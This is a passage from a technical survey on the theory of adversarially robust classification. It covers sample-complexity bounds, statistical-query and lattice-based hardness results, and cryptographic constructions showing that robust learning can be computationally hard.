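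| Input | f₁ | f₂ | All other classifiers | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| v | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The two classifiers disagree in exactly the same way at u and v, but f₁ is wrong at u and f₂ is wrong at v. The learner has no third classifier to break the tie. It cannot learn which one is right from the training data either, because the inputs come in a vast number of separate groups, each shuffled at random, and a new example almost always belongs to a group that the learner has not seen. The learner is also unlikely to have received the target itself, because thousands of other classifiers typically fit the training examples equally well.

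A third classifier would guarantee a correct majority, since at most one of the three can be a dissenter. For larger V, the construction allows up to 2^V − 1 dissenters at each input, so guaranteeing a correct majority requires at least 2·(2^V − 1) + 1 = 2^(V+1) − 1 classifiers, which is V*. With V = 10 that is 2,047 classifiers, and with V = 20 it is about 2.1 million.

This lower bound applies only to learners that have no access to the class except through RERM. A learner that knew the structure of the class could compute the majority label directly. The bound also concerns unusual classes, and for linear classifiers the number of calls is at most proportional to V. Each call counts as one step here, although for some classes even one call is intractable.

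### The gap between two Gaussians

These theorems seem to contradict Schmidt and colleagues' result that, in a Gaussian model, robustness can multiply the number of examples needed by about √d.

The 2026 theorems concern the hardest distribution for each kind of learning, whereas the Gaussian model is a single family of distributions on which ordinary learning is exceptionally easy. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have V = d, so the worst-case number of examples is on the order of d/α for both ordinary and robust learning. With d = 10,000 and α = 1%, that is about a million, ignoring constants. The earlier calculation with the same d gave one example for accuracy and at most 16 for robustness, both far below the worst case. Montasser and colleagues had already noted in 2019 that the Gaussian gap belongs to learning under specific distributions, where the theory is quite different.

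The tasks with a random table φ are also consistent with the theorems. A class that contains a robust classifier for every possible table can label all 2^(d−1) combinations of coordinates in every way, so its V is at least 2^(d−1). Robust learning of this class needs exponentially many examples, but so does ordinary learning in the worst case, such as when the last coordinate is always 0. The accurate classifier that can be learned from a few examples belongs to a much simpler class, whose classifiers use only the last coordinate. A robust learner for that class also needs few examples, but its guarantee is useless because every classifier in the class has a high robust error.

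The theorems do not predict that robust training will need as little data as ordinary training in practice. For standard neural networks, V grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. Under the theorems, a network with ten million weights would need on the order of a billion examples for α = 1%, with or without an opponent, but ordinary networks learn from far fewer. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether a vote among adversarially trained networks would reduce robust overfitting, in which robust error on new examples rises as training continues.

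### What the theorems assume

The learner must know the perturbation set, because RERM has to check every point in U(x). Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, call this a major drawback of the standard framework, since a learner cannot realistically know what changes an opponent will make. For example, a vote that is robust to small ℓ∞ changes has no guarantee against rotations.

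The theorems also use the constant-in-the-ball convention. Step 4 of the counting proof depends on it, because that step treats the training label of xᵢ as the correct label for every point in U(xᵢ). The theorems do not contradict the impossibility theorem of Gourdeau and colleagues, which uses the other convention.

Finally, V gives only an upper limit, and some combinations of class and perturbation set need far fewer examples. Montasser and colleagues consider an extreme case in which the class contains all functions, so V is infinite, and the opponent can replace any input with any other. Only a classifier that gives every input the same label can be robust, so in the realizable setting one example is enough to identify that label.

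A better measure might be the largest number of inputs whose entire perturbation sets the class can label in every combination. For linear classifiers on data in a Euclidean ball of radius 1, with ε = 0.1, this number is at most about 100 in any dimension. Robust learning always needs at least on the order of this many examples, but Montasser and colleagues found a class for which the measure is zero and robust learning is impossible. Ashtiani and colleagues report that in the realizable setting, given enough unlabelled inputs, the number of labelled examples needed is proportional to this measure, up to logarithmic factors, even when V is much larger. Finding a simple formula for the total number of examples that a given class and perturbation set require is still an open problem.

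### Allowing some tolerance in the radius

Often the kind of perturbation is clear but its size is not. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, argued that it makes little sense to demand the lowest possible error at a radius chosen somewhat arbitrarily. In their version, the opponent may move an input by up to ε, but the learner only has to do about as well as the best classifier in H does at the larger radius (1 + γ)ε. With γ = 0.1, a learner facing perturbations of up to 0.10 is compared with the best classifier at 0.11.

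This small concession let them avoid the dual VC dimension four years before the bagging results. Their simplest method trains an ordinary classifier on randomly perturbed examples and smooths its output, but the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the dimension d. A more complicated method needs a number of examples proportional to V·d·log(1 + 1/γ)/α², up to logarithmic factors.

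In 2025, Ashtiani and colleagues found a simpler learner for the case where some classifier in H has zero robust error at the larger radius:

1. Run RERM with perturbations of radius (1 + γ)ε.
2. To classify an input z, take the majority of the labels that the resulting classifier gives to the points within γε of z.

Smoothing removes isolated bad points like those that defeat proper learners. If the smoothed classifier is wrong at some z within ε of an example x, the original classifier must be wrong on at least half of the small ball around z. That ball lies entirely inside the ball of radius (1 + γ)ε around x, so the errors fill at least a share ½·(γ/(1 + γ))^d of the larger ball. A finite set of test points in the larger ball is enough to detect every region of errors that big, and RERM does work for finite perturbation sets. The learner needs on the order of

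V·(log V + d·log(1 + 1/γ))/α

examples, up to further logarithms and a term for δ.

The smoothed classifier usually lies outside H, and Ashtiani and colleagues proved that a learner sometimes has to choose a classifier outside H. Even with tolerance and Euclidean balls as perturbation sets, there are classes with V = 1 that no proper learner can learn.

Bagging now gives a smaller sample size without tolerance. It removes the factor d·log(1 + 1/γ), which is about 7,400 for CIFAR-10 images with d = 3,072 and γ = 0.1. But bagging may need a number of RERM calls exponential in V, while the tolerant learner needs only one, so tolerance can still greatly reduce computation.

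## Hardness for algorithms that use only statistical averages

A modest number of examples can be enough to identify a robust classifier, but the methods used to prove this may take exponentially long to run. It is difficult to show that no faster method exists, because the theory of NP-hardness concerns the worst possible input, whereas training examples are drawn at random from a distribution, and nobody has found a good way to connect the two. One alternative is to prove hardness for a restricted but broad class of algorithms, which Bubeck and colleagues did in 2018. They constructed a task in which a robust classifier exists, a number of examples proportional to d identifies it, and ordinary classification is trivial. Yet algorithms that learn only from statistical averages need exponentially many such averages to find a robust classifier, even for tiny perturbations.

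### Statistical queries

Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query (SQ) model in 1993. An SQ learner never sees a training example. It chooses a function ψ that gives each labelled example (x, y) a value between 0 and 1, and it receives a number v that satisfies

|v − E[ψ(x, y)]| ≤ τ,

where τ is the precision. It can choose each query after seeing the answers to earlier ones. Every v in this range is a valid answer, so the learner must succeed even when the errors are as unhelpful as possible.

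One can answer a query from data by averaging ψ over about 1/τ² examples. If each query uses a fresh sample, T queries take about T/τ² examples, so 1,000 queries at a precision of 0.01 take about 10 million examples.

Most learning methods fit the statistical query (SQ) model. Logistic regression and gradient descent use averages of a loss or of its gradient. *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) also lists spectral methods, methods based on moments, and many kinds of local search as examples. Adversarial training fits too, because for fixed network weights, the loss at the attacked version of an input x depends only on x and its label y.

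Even RERM fits this model, because a candidate's robust error is an average over examples. The model counts only queries, not the work of evaluating ψ, so searching the whole ball adds nothing to the count. RERM is still slow in this model because it needs a query for each candidate, and there may be exponentially many.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers are not SQ algorithms, because they use individual examples. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, is not one either. It can learn a parity function in polynomial time, because each example gives one linear equation modulo 2 about which bits the function uses. An SQ learner needs exponentially many queries for the same task, because averages barely depend on which bits the function uses.

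An SQ lower bound covers gradient descent only when the gradients have limited precision. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) proves that training on small batches is equivalent to SQ learning if the gradients are imprecise enough relative to the batch size. With extremely precise gradients, this training can simulate any algorithm that learns from examples.

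### Two distributions that look Gaussian

Bubeck and colleagues start with distributions of a single number. They want two that share many moments with the standard Gaussian (the j-th moment is the average of x^j), so that averages would hardly distinguish them, but that almost never produce the same values.

The Hermite polynomials provide both properties. There is one for each degree, starting with x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x, and the degree-n polynomial has n real roots. With suitable probabilities, a distribution on those n roots matches the first 2n − 1 moments of the Gaussian. The table shows the even moments for degrees 2 and 3. The odd moments are all zero by symmetry.

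| Distribution | Values and probabilities | Average of x² | Average of x⁴ | Average of x⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | continuous | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| Roots of x² − 1 | −1 and 1, each 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Roots of x³ − 3x | 0 with 2/3; −√3 and √3, each 1/6 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

One class uses the roots of the Hermite polynomial of degree n, and the other uses the roots of the one of degree n + 1. The two sets of roots alternate along the line, and the distance between them is at least on the order of 1/√n. For degrees 10 and 11, the closest pair is 0.33 apart.

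Bubeck and colleagues then shrink the values slightly and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/n. The moments that matched those of a standard Gaussian still match, because these steps leave a standard Gaussian unchanged. For large n, the noise is much smaller than the gaps, so the two resulting distributions, A and B, still overlap very little.

### Hiding the pattern in a subspace

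The inputs have d coordinates, and k perpendicular directions are chosen at random and kept secret. A positive example has an independent draw from A along each secret direction, and a negative example has a draw from B. In all other directions, both classes are standard Gaussian noise.

With k = 1, each class is a stack of thin parallel sheets, which researchers call "Gaussian pancakes". Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart introduced this construction in 2017 to study mixtures of Gaussians. The construction allows little robustness because sheets of opposite classes are only about 1/√n apart.

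More hidden directions increase the separation. If two points differ by at least g along each of k perpendicular directions, they are at least g√k apart by Pythagoras' theorem. Noise may put a few coordinates on the wrong side, so the proof assumes only that 90% of each example's hidden coordinates are on the correct side. A positive and a negative example then differ by the full gap in at least 80% of the hidden directions. Apart from rare exceptions, the classes are therefore separated by a distance on the order of √(k/n), and someone who knew the subspace could build a classifier that withstands perturbations of that order.

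### Why each query reveals so little

The learner does not know the subspace. Bubeck and colleagues pick it at random from an exponentially large family of subspaces that are all nearly perpendicular to one another. If a query has almost the same average under a class as under the standard Gaussian G, the average under G is a valid answer, and it contains no information about the subspace. We can bound the number of subspaces for which a query does better:

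1. For each subspace S, let r_S(x) be the density of the class divided by the density of G, minus 1. The query's average under the class differs from its average under G by E[ψ·r_S], where the average is over G.
2. Define the correlation of two subspaces S and T as E[r_S·r_T]. Let a be the largest correlation of a subspace with itself, and b the largest, in absolute value, between two different subspaces.
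3. Suppose the difference in step 1 is larger than τ for s subspaces. The sizes of these differences add up to more than sτ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, they add up to at most √(sa + s²b), because ψ never exceeds 1.
4. Therefore s is less than a/(τ² − b), as long as τ² is larger than b.

Matching moments make b very small. With one hidden direction and 19 matching moments, b is at most a·c²⁰, where c is the largest cosine of the angle between two directions in the family.

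For example, let d = 10,000 and k = 1, and use the roots of degrees 10 and 11 with noise of 0.1. There are more than 10^43 directions whose pairwise cosines are all below 0.2. Here a is about 2 and b is below 10^−13. Simulating a query at a precision of one in a million would take about a trillion examples, and each such query can give useful information about only some two trillion directions for each class. Even 10^30 queries would give no useful information about most of the directions. Yet someone who knew the direction could tell the classes apart about 98% of the time, and the logarithmic sample bound suggests that tens of thousands of examples are enough to identify it.

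The same argument applies to the classifier the learner outputs, since a classifier is also a function with values 0 and 1. For nearly every subspace, the classifier labels positive and negative examples "positive" at almost the same rate, so it does barely better than guessing. The task described so far is therefore hard even without an opponent.

The argument also limits the number of hidden directions. Each additional direction multiplies the correlations, and b stays negligible only if k/n is below a constant times log d/log n. The robust radius can therefore be at most on the order of √(log d/log n).

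### The coordinate that gives the label away

Bubeck and colleagues make ordinary learning easy by adding a coordinate that is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. Thresholding this coordinate at ρ/2 gives zero standard error, and logistic regression can learn this threshold in polynomial time.

As in the tasks with a random table φ, the opponent can erase this coordinate, here by moving inputs by ρ, so a robust classifier still faces the original hard task. The coordinate also does not help the learner find the subspace, because it contains only the label, which the training data already provide. The obstacle to robust learning here is the queries, rather than a lack of examples as with the random table.

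### The theorem and its parameters

Let n = d^γ for a small constant γ, and choose k as large as the argument allows. Bubeck and colleagues prove that the resulting task has these properties:

- Nearly all examples have a Euclidean length of at most a constant times √d.
- Some classifier has an exponentially small robust error at a radius on the order of 1/√γ.
- A number of examples proportional to d is enough to find a classifier with a robust error of 1% at that radius, given unlimited computation.
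- A linear classifier with no standard error is learnable in polynomial time.
- For every ε above ρ, an SQ learner needs exponentially many queries to achieve a robust error of 1% at radius ε, even when each query is exponentially precise.

Here "exponential" means exponential in some fixed power of d. The last item allows the learner more precision than any polynomial number of examples could simulate. A classifier that tolerates a large constant radius exists, but SQ learners cannot efficiently find one that tolerates a radius even barely above ρ.

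With a smaller n, the robust radius can grow almost as fast as √(log d). The lower bound then applies only to somewhat less precise queries, but simulating them would still take more than polynomially many examples. A change of coordinates gives the same radii for ℓ∞ perturbations, with data whose diameter is on the order of √(d·log d).

These radii are small compared with the data. Ignoring constants, √(log d) is about 2.8 and √d is about 55 when d = 3,072, and they are about 3.7 and 1,000 when d is a million. The robust classifier is therefore far from maximally robust. Bubeck and colleagues removed this weakness in their follow-up paper by relying on cryptography.

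The task is also artificial. Nothing suggests that the classes of photographs are encoded in Hermite roots along secret directions, and Bubeck and colleagues call whether hardness holds for natural distributions the most important open question about their thesis. The theorem proves that computation can be the obstacle to robust learning for SQ algorithms, but it does not establish what makes robust learning difficult for images.

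### Algorithms that the model leaves out

Bubeck and colleagues believed their task was hard for every efficient algorithm. They argued that nearest-neighbour methods would probably need exponentially many examples, because an input's distances to the two classes have very similar distributions. They also pointed out that the only problems known to have both exponential SQ hardness and a polynomial-time solution involved linear equations over finite fields, as parity does. Their task uses real numbers, so an efficient algorithm for it would have been a breakthrough.

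In 2021, two groups found efficient algorithms for closely related problems with real numbers. Diakonikolas and Kane (2021), in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction*, recover a hidden direction v when the data take only a few exact values along it. In the simplest case, every inner product ⟨v, xᵢ⟩ is a whole number nᵢ, and the method is as follows:

1. Take d + 1 examples. Since they have only d coordinates, there are numbers cᵢ, not all zero, such that c₁x₁ + … + c_{d+1}x_{d+1} = 0.
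2. Taking the inner product with v gives c₁n₁ + … + c_{d+1}n_{d+1} = 0. The cᵢ are known and the whole numbers nᵢ are not.
3. Find the nᵢ with the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm, which searches for short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions.
4. Solve the linear equations ⟨v, xᵢ⟩ = nᵢ for v.

The full algorithm uses 2d examples and also works when the values are combinations of a few known real numbers, such as Hermite roots. It would therefore solve the version of the 2018 task with one hidden direction if there were no added noise.

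In *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021) independently found a similar method that needs only d + 1 examples. In one problem they solved, the examples take values of exactly −1 or +1 along the hidden direction. The best earlier efficient algorithm needed about d² examples, and lower bounds for other restricted classes of algorithms had led researchers to think that no efficient algorithm could use fewer.

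These algorithms refute part of Bubeck and colleagues' argument for hardness beyond the SQ model. The 2017 SQ bound did not apply to distributions with exact values, but Diakonikolas and colleagues extended it to these distributions in 2024. LLL therefore outperforms every efficient SQ algorithm on a problem with real numbers, so finite fields are no longer the only exception.

LLL still does not solve the 2018 task because the data are too noisy. Diakonikolas and Kane's method requires the error in each value to be exponentially small in d, or roughly 10^−301 when d = 1,000, even in the simplest case and ignoring constants. In the 2018 task, the noise added to the Hermite roots has a standard deviation of 1/n, which shrinks only as a small power of d. Zadik and colleagues say that their method also fails under noise of this kind and does not get around the SQ bounds for thick pancakes. *Computational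 Complexity of Statistics* (2025) describes both LLL and Gaussian elimination as having very low tolerance for noise.

Noise alone does not guarantee hardness. Many researchers relied on the low-degree conjecture, which is roughly that if low-degree polynomials of the data cannot detect a pattern in a symmetric problem, then no comparably fast, noise-tolerant algorithm can. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) disproved it with a construction based on decoding noisy polynomials, and *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2026) rejects another version. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) gives a noisy problem, though not a symmetric one, that is easy even though low-degree methods suggest it is exponentially hard. Several of these examples depend on error-correcting codes built into the data, and the Hermite construction has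 no obvious counterpart to such a code. The examples are therefore a reason for caution, but not evidence that the task is easy.

### Hardness proofs based on lattices

Other later results strengthen the claim considerably. Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, studied a problem with equally spaced layers. Each example consists of a Gaussian vector x and a number

z = λ⟨v, x⟩ + noise, modulo 1,

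where v is a secret direction and λ sets how closely the layers are packed. The task is to distinguish these pairs from pairs in which z is random. Bruna and colleagues proved that if λ is at least 2√d and the noise is not too small, any efficient algorithm for this task would give an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. That rules out every kind of efficient algorithm, not just SQ learners, as long as the lattice problems really are hard.

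The problem leads directly to a classification task in which one class has z near 0 and the other has z near 1/2. Examples in the first class lie on layers 1/λ apart, and those in the second lie on layers halfway between them. If no efficient algorithm can tell z from a random number, then none can tell either class from a Gaussian, so none can tell the two classes apart.

Bruna and colleagues also extended the hardness to many hidden directions. With k of them, the separation is on the order of √k/λ, which is roughly a constant when λ is about √d and k is close to d. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2022) then extended the hardness to much wider spacing. It assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm solves learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations modulo a whole number when each equation contains a small random error. Under that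 assumption, the layered problem is hard even when λ is only d^0.01, or any other small positive power of d. Combining this with the extension to about d/2 hidden directions gives classes separated by on the order of d^0.49. That is close to the √d scale of the data and far more than the √(log d) of the 2018 theorem.

Wider spacing also makes the hidden direction easier to detect. Bruna and colleagues give an algorithm that detects a single hidden direction from the covariance of the data in time exponential in λ². This time is exponential in d when λ is near √d, but only slightly worse than polynomial when λ is close to √(log d). *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024) points out that the lattice-based hardness holds for every polynomial number of examples, so more examples don't otherwise help the learner.

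Bruna and colleagues present their result as an answer to the 2018 question about hardness outside the SQ model. Strictly, it answers a close variant of that question, because Hermite roots are not equally spaced. In *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues (2024) note that the lattice proofs are tailored to one pattern along the hidden direction, and that LWE may be the wrong starting point for other patterns.

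The additional evidence that the Hermite pattern is hard to detect also covers only restricted classes of algorithms. Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues proved a lower bound for sum-of-squares algorithms, a powerful family based on convex optimisation. The bound applies to one hidden direction, under mild conditions, when the number of matching moments is at most a power of log d.

Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025) cover a larger number of moments in *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*. Their result applies to any test that computes a low-degree polynomial of the whole dataset and compares it with a threshold. If the pattern matches n moments, where n may be a small power of d, such a test needs either close to d^(n/4) examples or a polynomial whose degree is a power of d. They also found patterns for which about d^(n/4) examples are enough, while the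 SQ bounds suggest about d^(n/2). The SQ model therefore overstates the difficulty of some of these problems, but both sample sizes are exponential when n is a power of d.

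## Hardness from cryptography

Bubeck and colleagues used cryptography to prove hardness in November 2018, six months after their SQ paper and before the lattice-based proofs appeared. Their new task is much simpler than the one with hidden directions, and its robust classifier withstands perturbations comparable in size to the data. One of their claims about that classifier did not follow from their proof, and Degwekar and colleagues found and fixed the problem the next year.

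### Problems that a secret makes easy

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. A program can compute it in polynomial time, but any polynomial-time algorithm that is given the output for a random input has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Multiplying two large primes is the best-known candidate. Almost all of cryptography relies on one-way functions, but nobody has proved that they exist. A proof would also settle the P versus NP question.

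Cryptographers can build two further tools from any one-way function. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. If it turns 500 bits into 1,000, it can produce at most 2^500 of the 2^1,000 possible strings, so someone with unlimited time could recognise its outputs by trying every seed. In a pseudorandom function F_k, a short secret key k determines a huge table of values. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell this table from one filled in at random, even if it can look up any entry.

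A trapdoor is secret information that makes a hard problem easy. For problems based on the product of two primes, the trapdoor is the primes.

### Generator outputs and random strings

Bubeck and colleagues' simplest task is the one from the volume argument, which is to distinguish the outputs of a pseudorandom generator from random strings of the same length. A maximally robust classifier exists, but no efficient classifier can do better than guessing, because a pseudorandom generator is defined as one whose outputs no efficient test can distinguish from random strings.

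To show that learning itself can be the obstacle, they needed a generator with a trapdoor, so that an efficient classifier exists but only someone with the secret can build it. They chose one that Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub published in 1986. It uses remainders after division by N = pq, where p and q are secret primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Call a number a residue if it is the remainder of some square and shares no factor with N. Every residue has four square roots, exactly one of which is itself a residue. The generator works as follows:

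1. Turn the seed into a residue x₀.
2. Find the square root of x₀ that is a residue and call it x₁. Find x₂ from x₁ in the same way, and so on.
3. Output 1 for each odd number in the chain x₁, x₂, … and 0 for each even one.

With p = 7 and q = 11, N is 77. If x₀ = 4, the square roots are 2, 9, 68 and 75. Only 9 is a quadratic residue, so it comes next in the chain, followed by 25, 16 and 4, and the output begins 1, 1, 0, 0. In practice N has hundreds of digits.

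One class contains seeds followed by the generator's output, and the other contains random strings. Anyone who knows the primes can recompute the output from the seed and compare. To find the right root of 4, for instance, they raise 4 to the power (7 + 1)/4 = 2, which leaves 2 after division by 7, and to the power (11 + 1)/4 = 3, which leaves 9 after division by 11. The root is 9, the only number below 77 that leaves both remainders.

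Without the primes, even one output bit is hard to predict. An easy test finds numbers x for which exactly one of x and N − x is a residue, but it does not show which. Both numbers have the same square, and the generator's root of that square is the one that is a residue. Since N is odd, one of x and N − x is odd and the other is even, so anyone who could predict the output bit could identify the residue. For N = 77, both 9 and 68 are roots of 4, and an output of 1 means that the generator's root is odd, so 9 is the residue. The quadratic residuosity assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm can identify residues in such pairs much better than by guessing.

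Under this assumption, every polynomial-time learner performs close to chance on some task in the family. Yet a number of examples proportional to the bit length of N is enough to identify a robust classifier. Adding a coordinate that reveals the label, as in the SQ task, makes ordinary classification easy, but the robust accuracy of polynomial-time learners stays close to chance.

### How many flips the trapdoor can undo

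Bubeck and colleagues also concluded that someone who knows the primes can compute the maximally robust classifier efficiently. Degwekar and colleagues pointed out that this does not follow, because the maximally robust classifier and the efficient one are different. The maximally robust classifier finds the distance from the input to the nearest possible output, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently, even with the primes. The efficient classifier recomputes the output from the seed, and it fails if the opponent changes a single bit of the seed, since a different seed starts a different chain.

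With the primes, one can still undo a few flipped bits by checking every string within that many flips of the input. A 10,000-bit input has about 50 million strings within 2 flips, 8 × 10^17 within 5, and 3 × 10^33 within 10. The search takes polynomial time for any constant number of flips, but the exponent grows with that number. The inefficient classifier withstands at least 500 flips if the seed makes up at most half of the string.

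It is an open problem whether the primes allow an efficient classifier to withstand a growing number of flips. Degwekar and colleagues describe a version of the generator that squares numbers instead of taking roots and ends its output with the last number in the chain, written out in full. They call it a long-standing open question in computational number theory whether the primes help at all if the opponent deletes that number. The 2018 task may therefore have no efficient robust classifier to learn at large radii.

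### A repair with error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a decoder can recover it after some bits have changed. Degwekar and colleagues use a code that turns n bits into a string whose length d is proportional to n. An efficient decoder can recover the original n bits after any d/8 bits of the string are flipped.

They combine it with a problem that Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant had used to show that ordinary learning can be hard, in which the learner sees x and a bit and must decide whether the bit is F_k(x) or its opposite. In the repaired task, an example of the first class is a 0 followed by the encoding of (x, F_k(x)), and an example of the second class is a 1 followed by the encoding of (x, 1 − F_k(x)). This task has all the properties that the trapdoor generator was meant to provide:

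- Ordinary classification is trivial, because the first bit is the label.
- Someone with the key can classify robustly and efficiently by ignoring the first bit, decoding the rest, and comparing the decoded bit with F_k(x). This works after any d/8 flips.
- An opponent who sets the first bit to 0 leaves the learner to predict F_k(x) for an x that it has almost certainly never seen. No efficient learner can do this better than chance.

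When d = 10,000, the classifier with the key withstands 1,250 flips, while the opponent needs at most one flip to defeat every efficient learner. The obstacle is computation rather than data. If the key has 128 bits, the logarithmic sample bound shows that about 9,300 examples are enough for a robust error of 1%, with a 1% chance of failure, but applying RERM here means searching through 2^128 keys.

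The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, the weakest assumption that can support most cryptography. Other codes can raise the tolerance to just under a quarter of the bits, and Degwekar and colleagues sketch a variant that approaches half.

Letting the learner choose its own examples would not help, since a pseudorandom function's value on a new input remains unpredictable even to someone who can look up its values on other inputs. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes a related result by Dana Angluin and Michael Kharitonov, who proved that some decryption functions are hard to learn even when the learner can request the label of any input.

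Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge that the repaired task has a weakness as an account of adversarial examples, because the perturbations have little to do with the task's difficulty. The adversary only removes the hint given by the first bit, and without that bit even ordinary classification would be impossible for an efficient learner.

### Tasks with no efficient robust classifier

Replacing F_k with a function g that no efficient program can predict gives a task with no efficient robust classifier. A classifier with unlimited time can still decode the input and compute g, so it again withstands d/8 flips. This construction needs no unproven assumption, because a g with randomly chosen values is almost certainly unpredictable to every efficient program.

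Counting programs shows why. If x has 100 bits, the table has 2^100 entries. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that any particular program agrees with a random table on more than 51% of its entries is at most e^(−2 × 0.01² × 2^100), or about e^(−2.5 × 10^26). There are only about e^(7 × 10^25) programs of up to 10^26 bits (more than 12 trillion terabytes), so almost certainly none of them does that well. The same argument applies to the tasks with a random table φ, where a robust classifier needs an exponentially long program as well as exponentially many examples.

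The drawback is that whatever produces the data must also compute g, so no efficient process could generate the examples. Degwekar and colleagues avoid this with a one-way permutation f, a one-way function that rearranges the strings of n bits, and a bit b(x) that is easy to compute from x but hard to guess from f(x). They encode the pair (f(x), b(x)) for one class and (f(x), 1 − b(x)) for the other. To generate an example, one picks x first and computes both parts from it. The classifier has only f(x), so it would have to predict b(x) from f(x) to check the bit. This version relies on the unproven assumption that one-way permutations exist.

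### Noisy parity checks

In another task by Degwekar and colleagues, the perturbations cause the difficulty. Gaussian elimination solves linear equations modulo 2 when every equation is exact. If a small random share of the equations are wrong, nobody knows an efficient method, and the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption is that none exists. For n unknowns, the best known algorithm needs 2^(O(n/log n)) time and a similar number of equations.

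Each input in the task has d = 8n bits, with no extra coordinate that reveals the label. The first class contains every string that passes 2n parity checks, each of which requires an even number of 1s in certain positions. The second class contains the same strings with every bit flipped. Given enough examples, Gaussian elimination recovers both classes completely, so a learner can tell them apart without error and even generate new examples of each.

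The checks hide a trapdoor. Half of them began as sparse checks on t positions each, where t is odd and about √n/3, and no position appears in more than t sparse checks. The other half are dense, and adding random combinations of them to the sparse checks disguises the sparse ones. Under the LPN assumption, the whole collection looks random.

Someone who knows the n sparse checks can classify robustly. A member of the first class passes all of them, and a member of the second fails all of them, because flipping an odd number of bits turns an even count of 1s into an odd one. Each bit the opponent flips changes the outcome of at most t checks. With n = 1,000,000 and t = 331, a thousand flips change at most 331,000 outcomes, so members of the first class still pass most checks and members of the second still fail most.

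Under the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption, if an opponent flips t random bits of the input, no efficient learner can classify better than chance, even though it has learned the two unperturbed classes perfectly. The inputs have to be very long for this to hold. With inputs of n = 10,000 bits, t is only 31, and a single run of Gaussian elimination would already expose some of the sparse parity checks.

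The trapdoor tolerates far fewer flips than the error-correcting code does. The efficient classifier withstands on the order of √d flips, for example a thousand flips in 8 million bits, or about 0.01%. An inefficient classifier for a random code withstands flips in a tenth of the bits. Degwekar and colleagues argue that no efficient classifier is robust to that many flips, under the stronger assumption that decoding stays hard even for someone who has had unlimited time to study the code but can keep only a polynomial amount of notes.

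The paper also builds a similar task from learning with errors (LWE), with arithmetic modulo a large number q instead of 2. A classifier with the trapdoor tolerates ℓ∞ changes of up to q/4d, while an inefficient classifier tolerates changes up to a limit proportional to q. The paper describes these tasks as more natural than the one with a pseudorandom function, because recognising noisy codewords was a problem that arose independently of robust classification.

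### From a hard task back to a one-way function

Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose that a robust classifier is right at least 90% of the time, and that an efficient opponent can perturb examples so that every efficiently learned classifier is right at most 60% of the time. Then one-way functions exist. In outline, the proof builds one as follows:

1. Use random bits to generate a set of training examples, a label, a fresh example with that label, and the opponent's perturbed version of it.
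2. Output the training examples and the perturbed example, and keep the label hidden.
3. Suppose that someone could efficiently reverse this function, by finding random bits that lead to the same output. Those bits would include a label.
4. That label would usually be right. The robust classifier can tell the perturbed classes apart, so few perturbed examples could have come from either class. Reversing the function would therefore be an efficient way to learn a good classifier, which contradicts the assumption.

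A gap narrower than 90% against 60% can also imply that one-way functions exist. Under the conditions that Degwekar and colleagues give for other constants, they would exist if a robust classifier were right 99% of the time and no efficient learner could exceed 97% against the same opponent.

The construction requires an efficient way to generate the data. The task with a random table g lacks one, so the converse does not apply to it. If it did, the existence of that task would prove that one-way functions exist.

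Some tasks would even yield public-key encryption, which lets anyone encrypt a message that only the holder of a private key can read. To encrypt a bit, the sender generates an example of the corresponding class and applies the opponent's perturbation. The recipient decrypts it with the robust classifier. This works only if senders can generate fresh examples and the recipient can create the task together with its robust classifier. The noisy-parity task meets both conditions, and its hardness proof is the same as the security proof for an encryption scheme that Michael Alekhnovich published in 2003.

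### Whether natural tasks could be this hard

Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if public-key encryption, or even a one-way function, arose from classifying images. They therefore offer the optimistic interpretation that when a robust classifier exists for a natural task, an efficient algorithm can find it, but researchers haven't discovered that algorithm yet.

The theorem by itself gives little support to this conclusion. Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so a natural task that implied their existence would not contradict anything. The argument relies on a separate intuition that photographs do not have cryptography hidden in them. That is plausible for public-key encryption, which needs a carefully planted secret, but less clear for one-way functions, which need not resemble ciphers. Rendering software, for example, quickly turns a description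 of a scene into a picture, but recovering the description from the picture is much harder.

Simple classifiers can be hard to learn for cryptographic reasons too. Zhao describes a theorem about rules that output "positive" only when several linear classifiers all do. Under lattice assumptions, no efficient learner, proper or improper, can learn such rules once the number of linear classifiers grows as any fixed positive power of the dimension. Zhao adds that the result is only as strong as the assumption and the distribution of inputs, which comes from an encryption scheme. This fits Degwekar and colleagues' view that the hardness comes from specially designed data.

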